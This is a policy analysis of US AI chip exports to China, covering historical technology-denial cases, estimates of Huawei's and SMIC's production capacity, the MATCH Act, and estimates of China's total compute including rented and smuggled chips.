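In year 2, China makes 0.67 million fewer chips' worth of compute than it would without imports, but the million it imports more than makes up for the loss. In year 3, the loss grows to 1.91 million, more than it imports. By year 4, China has had less compute over the whole period than if it had imported nothing. If imports had no effect on the growth of its own production, China would gain a million chips' worth of compute every year.

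The result depends heavily on how fast domestic output grows. Doubling every year would mean making 16 times as much by year 4, which is hard to believe for an industry short of memory and good machines. If output grew by 30% a year instead, and imports cut that growth by the same fifth, to 24%, the yearly effect would not turn negative until year 6. Imports would also have to continue throughout.

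China's chip shortage suggests that imports currently take almost no sales from domestic chipmakers. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to The Straits Times.

Continued supply could still slow the growth of China's chip industry. Chinese chipmakers can presumably charge more during a shortage, and 600,000 H200s would bring prices down. Investors might also hesitate to pay for a new factory if they expected Nvidia to return. But the state can make up for lost revenue with subsidies and for lost customers with mandates, and it has been doing both. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the Associated Press that China's pursuit of self-sufficiency is unlikely to change whether or not Nvidia can sell there. He may be right, but China's progress can still be faster or slower depending on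 how many customers its chipmakers have.

Beijing appears to think that American chips would displace Chinese ones, since it is restricting imports of chips that its own companies want. Its reported rules would limit that displacement by admitting H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserving inference for Chinese chips, which can already do much of that work. China would then import the American chips that add most to its AI and refuse the ones most likely to take customers from Huawei. Washington can decide how many chips to offer, but as long as Beijing controls imports, it can block the sales that would displace Chinese chips as the administration hopes.

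## What happened when technology was withheld or supplied before

China planned its own chip industry before Washington imposed restrictions and pushed harder afterwards, so China's case alone can't show how much withholding technology matters. Governments have faced similar choices over computers, satellites and nuclear fuel, and most of those cases are old enough to show how well the homegrown substitutes worked.

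### Computers for the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that agreed which technologies, including computers, to keep from the Soviet Union and its partners. The Soviet Union already built computers, but in the 1960s it chose to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers introduced in 1964. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision in about 1964, but the official history dates the decision to December 1969. By then the copies, known as Ryad, had become a joint project with Soviet allies in Eastern Europe, according to the CIA.

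Moscow hoped that copying IBM would save time and money, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a report from the 1970s, found that the work was at least three years behind schedule and that large-scale production was still several years away. Moscow also wanted compatibility with IBM's machines. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Soviet computers divided data into units of a different size, which made it harder to exchange information with them.

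Ryad was out of date by the time it reached production. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, called it backward by Western and Japanese standards, though of considerable economic and political importance. Some Soviet customers still bought American computers. Time magazine reported that Aeroflot, the state airline, bought two Univacs in 1975, for about $5 million each, to handle international reservations.

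It is unclear how far the controls caused the Soviet decision. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) finds that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy during the 1960s, but the declassified assessment *Soviet RYAD Computers: A Program in Trouble* (National Security Archive) describes Ryad as a belated response to the need to modernise.

The controls also let a lot of technology through. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, cites a US Defense Department estimate that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75% of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services. According to the study, the most important reason for the remaining gap was probably that the Soviet economy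 could not absorb or spread the technology it acquired. Western factories had already advanced by the time Soviet engineers finished copying one.

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* nevertheless concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. CoCom failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival. But someone who mainly wants to keep China behind until 2030 would count a four-to-six-year lead in chips as a success.

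The history of the Soviet chemical industry offers some support for supplying a rival with technology. The industry bought technology and equipment from Western companies and became dependent on them instead of learning to manage alone. In one case, plant managers made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise.

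### Intel's processors and the Sunway TaihuLight

In early 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying four Chinese institutions, citing concerns about nuclear research. One was the centre in Guangzhou that ran Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The timing alone does not prove that the denial backfired.

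But the embargo did not produce TaihuLight. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) writes that the embargo probably made no difference to the schedule, because the machine was already due to get Chinese ShenWei processors. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) traces the ShenWei line back to at least 2006.

The embargo did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade. Feldman says many people expected new Intel processors to bring the machine to around 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion calculations a second, well before TaihuLight came online. Instead it had to wait for a Chinese upgrade, which Dongarra's September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*, listed for 2017.

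TaihuLight was also a weaker substitute than its ranking suggested. Its processor roughly matched Intel's newest equivalent in peak arithmetic but fetched data from memory little more than a quarter as fast. On the HPCG benchmark, which depends heavily on moving data, it reached only 0.3% of its peak speed. In June 2017 it ranked first on the main list of supercomputers but fifth on HPCG, according to HPCwire (2017).

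Existing programs ran slowly on TaihuLight until someone rewrote them for the new chip. Ten people worked on one atmospheric model, and its code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Huawei's customers face similar problems today with memory and with moving code from CUDA.

The embargo had more influence on what China built next. In his slides, Dongarra summed up the Chinese attitude after 2015 as "Anything but from the US" and wrote that China's planned next-generation supercomputer, about ten times as fast as TaihuLight, would use no American chips.

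### American satellites after 1999

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites from its ordinary export list to its munitions list, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records. American companies had allegedly helped China find out why its rockets were failing. The stricter rules, known as ITAR, also applied to American parts in foreign satellites. The French company Alcatel responded by advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, which it could launch on a Chinese rocket.

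The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review estimates that American makers lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion in sales, and reports that Alcatel's market share doubled to more than 20% by 2004. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* cites these losses as a warning in the debate over AI chips.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, finds the warning overstated. The market figures count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, and the first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, so ITAR-free competition can explain little of the fall in the American share, which had mostly happened by then. Hoffner gives more weight to the dot-com crash, which bankrupted several American space companies. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69% with the strict rules still in force, and Alcatel's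 successor had dropped its ITAR-free line. A State Department investigation found that the company's most profitable "ITAR-free" model had contained controlled American parts all along.

The rules may have done more lasting damage to American makers of components. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an industry figure named Fleeter says that if the United States had been a more open supplier, nobody abroad would have developed their own star trackers or radios, but now "everyone has learned". In a later government survey, more than a fifth of respondents said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to avoid or design out American parts. Foreign companies could keep those skills even after the ITAR-free satellites disappeared. Hoffner also points out that more research is needed on how much the rules slowed China, which was their purpose.

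### China's use of GPS

The United States let China use its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free. Chinese scientists and officers began arguing for a national alternative in the 1980s, but money was short and some leaders saw no need to replace a free service, according to Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014) in *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*. Support grew in the 2000s, when China was richer and its leaders wanted to end their reliance on GPS. China also tried joining Europe's Galileo system, but Europe would not make it a full member. Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, thought this left China no good reason to accept a minor role.

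The result was BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, which began regional service in 2003 and global service in 2020. By Pollpeter and colleagues' count, that took 34 years, compared with 22 for GPS. In 2014 BeiDou was accurate to 10 metres and the newest GPS satellites to 3 metres.

Free access to GPS kept China dependent on it for a long time. As late as 2010, GPS had 95% of China's market for satellite-navigation receivers, and Chinese banks, power companies and transport systems relied on it. Even Chinese border patrols with BeiDou equipment still seemed to use GPS when they needed a more precise position. But China's military still wanted its own system, and switching later became easier because foreign companies began making receivers that worked with both. An AI lab can't move between CUDA and Huawei's software as easily.

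### Enriched uranium

Nuclear fuel is the closest historical match to selling chips while withholding chipmaking tools. Most power reactors need uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the United States sold other countries the fuel and tried to keep enrichment technology from spreading.

Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* that nuclear assistance gave suppliers influence. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. In her case studies, Gibbons finds that the offer of help helped persuade countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made it harder for them to seek weapons later.

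Customers lost confidence in American supplies of enriched uranium in the 1970s. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, and a 1978 law required it to seek stricter terms from countries that already had agreements. By then two European groups, Urenco and Eurodif, were developing their own enrichment capacity. Both had started before 1974, so the American failures strengthened an existing wish for independence.

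Harvey reports in *From Theory to Reality* that most countries with nuclear power still buy their enriched fuel. Timbie calls the international market the most reliable and economical source, but notes that some countries want their own plants for energy security or to keep up with their neighbours. Guarantees of supply have not removed that wish, and Harvey reports that many countries object to them because they fear losing the right to set their own energy policy.

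A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a fuel seller has more leverage over its customer than a chip seller does. The fuel seller's position is closer to that of a company renting out compute.

### What separates the outcomes

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Earlier domestic programme | Time to a substitute | Quality of the substitute | Influence the supplier kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
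| Soviet computers, withheld | Yes | Roughly ten years from the leaked decision | A copy of an ageing design | Occasional sales, but no control over the copies |
| Intel processors, withheld | Yes, since at least 2006 | About two years planned for Tianhe-2 | TaihuLight had strong arithmetic and weak memory | Little over the next machines |
| Satellites, restricted | Yes, in Europe | Three years to market, six to launch | Still used some American parts | Regained most of the market |
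| GPS signals, supplied free | None at first | 34 years | Less accurate than GPS in 2014 | 95% of receivers in China in 2010 |
| Reactor fuel, supplied on conditions | In a few countries | Many never tried | European plants sold fuel worldwide | Treaty commitments |

Part of the difference is how hard each product is to make. For TaihuLight, China needed a good chip design and a factory that could make 28-nanometre chips, at a time when Chinese factories could still buy most foreign machines. BeiDou's most important parts were its atomic clocks, and China added Swiss ones as backups after the first of the newer satellites had trouble with its Chinese clocks. A leading AI chip is probably the hardest of the group to replace, because it needs better lithography and memory than China can make or freely buy.

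AI chips also advance much faster than satellite navigation did. GPS satellites first launched in 1989 were accurate to 7.6 metres, and those first launched in 2010 to 3 metres, an improvement of about 2.5 times in 21 years. The compute used to train a leading AI model grows by more than that each year. China could take three decades to build BeiDou and still end up with something useful, but an AI chip that arrives ten years late would be more like Ryad. It could still matter to the military, though. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that the Soviet Union remained dangerous even though it trailed in technology from the 1970s.

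Denial is harder to maintain when there are several suppliers. Toshiba refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. The Soviets then used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers. In the 1970s, CoCom's members were approving thousands of exceptions a year. With AI hardware, Washington has to persuade fewer companies and countries, so denial should work better than it did against the Soviets. *Hard Then, Harder Now* still predicts that the controls will weaken as they expand and allies lose patience.

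Buyers also have more to fear from dependence when there are few suppliers. A country that buys reactor fuel can turn to another seller if the United States refuses to supply it, which makes it easier to forgo an enrichment plant. China has no comparable second source of leading AI chips. If it can't trust American supply, it has to make its own chips or do without them.

American policy has damaged that trust before. During the Cold War, presidents tightened and loosened export controls in response to events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy. Washington's 2025 reversal on the H20 chip, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, followed the same pattern.

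China therefore has a strong motive to find a substitute for AI chips, but making one is unusually difficult. Ryad is the closest precedent, though China is much better placed than the Soviet Union was. Soviet managers gained little by adopting new technology, while Chinese companies compete for customers and are already developing the technology they obtain. The Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), which compares denial in several industries, also predicts that the American controls will speed up China's push for independence. These cases suggest that denial is more likely to strengthen an existing programme than to start one, and that the first products will probably perform worse than their specifications imply.

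### The programmes nobody remembers

A list of famous cases makes replacing a withheld technology look easier than it is, because people remember TaihuLight for topping a world ranking but forget programmes that a government cancelled after five years. Suppose 20 countries each lose access to a technology, and 5 replace it while 15 give up. If historians write about all 5 successes but only 3 of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 5 in 8, or 63%, when the true rate is 25%.

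A case can also look like a success because people stop following it too soon. Hoffner notes that the market figures in studies of the satellite rules almost always end by 2008, before the American recovery. The ITAR-free satellite programme was abandoned, but opponents of export controls still cite it as a success.

When supply works, it leaves even less of a record. A country that is content to buy reactor fuel never builds an enrichment plant, so there is no plant to study. The BeiDou case is unusual because Chinese officials argued for years about whether they needed it, so we can see that free GPS signals were one of the things holding it back.

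The five cases are also a poor guide to what a smaller country could do, because the substitutes came from the Soviet bloc, China and Western Europe, which all had large budgets and many engineers. The cases are more useful for understanding how substitution happens than for estimating how often it happens.

A fairer test would start with every technology that CoCom restricted in a year such as 1970 and follow each for 20 years, whether or not the Soviets replaced it. Liu and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale in their study of the 2007 American rule.

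## How far China's own chip industry has come

Chinese companies already train and run AI models on Chinese chips, but China can't yet make many of those chips without foreign parts. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and probably won't catch up by 2030. But China could stop using Nvidia's chips much sooner if it accepted having far less compute than the United States.

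### How much compute Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates how much AI computing power Huawei can produce in a year by multiplying the number of AI chips Huawei can finish by the speed of each one in H100-equivalents. Memory is the part Huawei has most trouble getting, so Epoch AI adds up the memory available from each source and calculates how many chips that would be enough for.

The table repeats the calculation for 2026. The Ascend 910C's speed comes from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

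| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All sources | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 870,000 |

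The total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which would put Huawei's output at 3.8% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is six to seven times as fast. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

About a third of Huawei's chips in the table need foreign memory. The other 990,000 amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output, which is a better measure of what China could make alone. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative.

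Forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low before. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips that year, and they thought it might make fewer. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that the maximum was 200,000, while Nvidia had warned of a million. But Huawei relied heavily on logic dies from TSMC and on HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese parts.

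### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's projections depend mostly on how fast Chinese companies can expand HBM production.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

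The first scenario uses forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM that year, because other Chinese chip designers will want more of it. The smuggling scenario is deliberately implausible, because that much memory would cost more than $40 billion.

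Epoch AI assumes that China will make 2 million memory wafers a month in 2030, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and use 30% of them for HBM. It also has to guess the speed and memory of a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. The scenario is rough, but in it Nvidia would still be far ahead even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

The 1% figure for 2028 is an estimate of what Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can support. It leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026, so China's total output could be higher. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but it could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

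### Memory

Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. A stack of memory works only if every layer does, so small manufacturing faults can waste much of the output. If a stack has eight layers and each has an 82% chance of being sound, the stack will work 20% of the time (0.82⁸). Raising each layer's chance to 95% would raise the yield to 66%, so CXMT could more than triple its usable output without buying more machines.

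Epoch AI expects better yields and new factories to narrow the gap quickly. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the total gap:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

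So memory matters most now, but by 2028 the slowness of Huawei's chips will matter almost as much. The gap is smaller if one counts how fast the chips can read from memory instead of how fast they calculate. On that measure, which is more useful for much of the work of running a finished model, the same Chinese-HBM chips reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

### SMIC's factories

*Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's best process. The chip was denser than SMIC's earlier chips but still used much more energy than its foreign competitors for the same work.

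SMIC also wastes more of its silicon. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of its 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies suffer most, because defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. If a share *y* of dies with area *A* work, then the share that work at area *B* is

*y* to the power (*B* ÷ *A*).

Epoch AI cites a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. Huawei roughly doubled the share of dies it can use by shrinking them, which helps explain why the newer 950 scores lower in H100-equivalents than the 910C.

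Huawei also has to share SMIC's factories. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 Chinese companies competing for production. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. New factories won't help quickly, since some of the equipment SMIC orders takes more than 24 months to arrive, according to 24-ore's *SMIC*. If logic dies run short before memory does, Epoch AI's projections for Huawei are too high.

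### Lithography and the MATCH Act

SMIC makes its best chips with foreign immersion machines, which are deep-ultraviolet lithography machines that print through a layer of water to get finer lines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China began producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use in July 2026. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

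Extreme-ultraviolet machines are further away. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing one, but gave no date. James reports that a Chinese prototype exists but has made no chips.

Another Chinese effort shows how much work remains. In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed a prototype light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. The company needs another three to five years to commercialize the technology (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML's early demonstration equipment produced about 10 watts in 2007, and its later machines produced well over 100. This comparison probably overstates Langdao's progress, because the company seems to measure the light where it is generated, before the optics lose some of it. A complete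 machine also needs much more than a light source. China may move faster than ASML did because it knows the method works, but nothing it has shown contradicts Epoch AI's view that Chinese-made advanced machines won't arrive before 2030.

Until then SMIC's progress depends on foreign machines, and the MATCH Act aims to cut those off. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two parts of the bill:

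- It bans exports of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China.
- It names five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and presumes that Washington will refuse licences for equipment, parts and technical support for their factories.

The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a future president couldn't relax the controls on their own, because Congress would have written them into law.

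Servicing may matter as much as sales. American toolmakers already can't maintain equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can. In April 2026, Bernstein analysts thought the bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level and make existing machines almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Congress has since softened the bill. Eastland reports that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright.

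In early December 2026, the MATCH Act, like the Chip Security Act, was still waiting for Congress to vote on the annual defence bill. If it passes, its effect will depend heavily on how many servicing licences Washington grants. A strict policy would probably delay Chinese self-supply by years, since five domestic machines a year can't replace what SMIC now buys from ASML. It would also guarantee buyers for every machine Chinese toolmakers produce.

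### Packaging and stacked chips

Huawei plans to double the speed of its AI chips with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of this fourfold improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages are riskier to make because one failed connection can waste all the good dies and memory inside.

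Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Foreign companies have sent chips there for assembly for decades, and Huawei hopes to use that experience to get around its lithography problem. Its LogicFolding method splits a chip's circuits between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. This fits more transistors over the same area and shortens the distance some signals travel. Huawei has put its first phone chip made this way into mass production and says the chip's transistor density rose by 53.5%, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*.

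AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone-sized dies work, so if dies are paired at random, both work in about half the pairs. Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, so both work in only about 1% of pairs. Testing dies before bonding them avoids some of this waste. AI chips also draw hundreds of watts, and the heat is harder to remove from a stack.

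Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, though such a chip would use more power and cost more than one made on that process. Nvidia expects to stack its own, much denser dies in 2028.

Export controls do little to stop Huawei from trying to bond two layers, because they don't cover most of the tools for it. Chinese companies seem to be buying these tools. At Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The controls do cover some of the equipment Huawei would need to add a third layer.

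### Huawei's software

The same hardware can run much faster with different software. Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Counts in H100-equivalents don't measure this difference.

CANN has caused serious trouble for people who train models with it. Blablová and Rahman describe frequent crashes and poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

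Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA but could become competitive as Chinese labs that are short of compute use it. Huawei can also apply what it learns from those labs to its next chip. The company has released much of CANN's code and is connecting it to PyTorch and Triton. Its Ascend 950 chip also has hardware support for the way CUDA organises calculations, which should make Nvidia code easier to adapt. Denying China American chips helps Huawei improve its software by sending it users. Nearly all the other bottlenecks are physical, and more users won't fix them.

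### What large clusters cost

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. The table compares the two systems using Blablová and Rahman's figures for chip speed and power. The NVL72 figures are based on Nvidia's B200 chip. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

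| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed in 16-bit calculations | 289 petaflops | 162 petaflops |
| Power rating of the chips alone | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts |
| Link speed per chip | 400 gigabytes a second | 900 gigabytes a second |

Huawei's system is 1.8 times as fast on paper, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about twice as much chip power for each calculation. The real power gap may be larger, because the ratings leave out networking and cooling, and Huawei has more chips to connect. Jensen Huang is right that cheap electricity makes the extra power use easier for China to accept.

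According to The Straits Times, a CloudMatrix 384 costs $8 million, which is too much for many Chinese AI developers, especially small ones. Each system also uses hundreds of chips that other Chinese buyers are waiting for.

Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 connected chips in late 2026. Any chip in Nvidia's NVL72 can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Huawei can't provide that many direct connections in so large a system. Neighbouring chips will communicate quickly, while data for distant chips will pass through shared links that may be congested. This design suits some models better than others. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, has many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time, so engineers can spread the parts across thousands of weak chips. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well the system handles other work.

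Huawei also says its largest clusters could connect a million processors, according to Infostart's *Nagyot tervez villantani a Huawei, feladja a leckét az amerikai konkurensnek* (2026). That is two-thirds of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs expected that year, Huawei's better chip, would fill only 39 of its 8,192-chip systems.

### The more optimistic evidence

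In September 2026 Huawei said that its Ascend 960DT, a chip designed for training, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to ServerNews. Epoch AI's figure of a 17.5-fold gap in speed per chip in 2027 compares Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops in 4-bit calculations, with Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2 petaflops. If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950 and arrives on its new date, the gap will be about ninefold for most of the year.

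Huawei would still need memory for the new chip, so the earlier date may improve the quality of its chips more than it increases their number.

Chinese companies have also shown that they can train models without American chips. In January 2024 iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model followed a year later. Alibaba says it will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. As of mid-2025, though, the training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand of its chips, while leading American runs used far more. Chinese hardware can train useful models, but it is unclear whether there will be enough of it to keep up with American labs.

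The most optimistic forecast, from the bank UBS, is that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

### How 90% of China can be about 1% of Nvidia

UBS's forecast looks incompatible with Epoch AI's, but a share of the Chinese market depends on imports as well as on Chinese output:

domestic share = Chinese chips ÷ (Chinese chips + imported chips)

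In Epoch AI's 2028 scenario, Huawei produces about 1 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese designers get about a third of CXMT's HBM, so China's total might be 1.5 million. If China then imported only 170,000 H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would have 90% of its market while producing about 1.5% as much compute as Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year. UBS may well expect higher Chinese output than this, but its percentage is consistent with output this low.

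The answer also depends on which chips one counts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects China's compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. Unlike a market share, that figure includes chips already installed, smuggled chips and the 2.8 million H100-equivalents IFP expected Chinese companies to rent abroad.

IFP made that forecast before the November 2026 rule on remote access. If the rule ended all of this renting, and every rented chip was American-designed, China's total would fall to 6 million H100-equivalents, 3.1 million of them from Chinese-designed chips. The share from Chinese-designed chips would rise from 35% to just over half, with no increase in Chinese production.

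## How each option changes the pace of China's AI progress

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies had access to compute equal to 4.6 million H100s and would have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. Selling chips to China raises that total, and cutting off its access to rented chips lowers it. The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to predict, because the best of them have stayed about six months behind America's even though Chinese labs have a small fraction of the compute that American labs have.

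### Where China's compute comes from

IFP attributes 24% of China's compute to renting abroad and 22% to smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Chinese companies therefore get nearly half of this compute without an approved sale to China. The rest comes from Chinese chips and legally bought American ones.

China's legal chip purchases add less compute than the number of chips suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, puts them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100s because the H20 does arithmetic much more slowly. An H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, so counting in H100-equivalents understates what legal sales have given China.

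| Estimate | Date | China's total | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 million | Not counted | 660,000 |
| ChinaTalk, counting chips | April 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third | 452,000 by end of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Not given | Not given |
| IFP | October 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1 million | About 1 million |
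| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About 6 million | 1.2 million | Not given |

The 6 million in the last row follows from ChinaTalk's estimate that China rents the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly a fifth of its compute. Hutong Research puts the rented share at about 30%.

The totals differ partly because China kept adding chips. Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. But IFP's and ChinaTalk's latest totals are only a month apart, so most of the difference between them must come from their methods. IFP and ChinaTalk agree much more closely on how much China rents than on how much it has altogether.

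ChinaTalk's two April estimates match almost exactly, but this is only limited reassurance because the second depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The second estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Running finished models keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time raises that to 431,000, and training adds 128,000, for a total of about 560,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. At 10%, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

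The smuggling range that Feith cited, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimated about 530,000 from court cases and press investigations of missing chips, and about 700,000 from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. The alleged cases alone come to almost 300,000, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of that. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks investigators have found between 10% and 80% of it.

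Epoch AI's middle estimate is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, although its chip count is only 23% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

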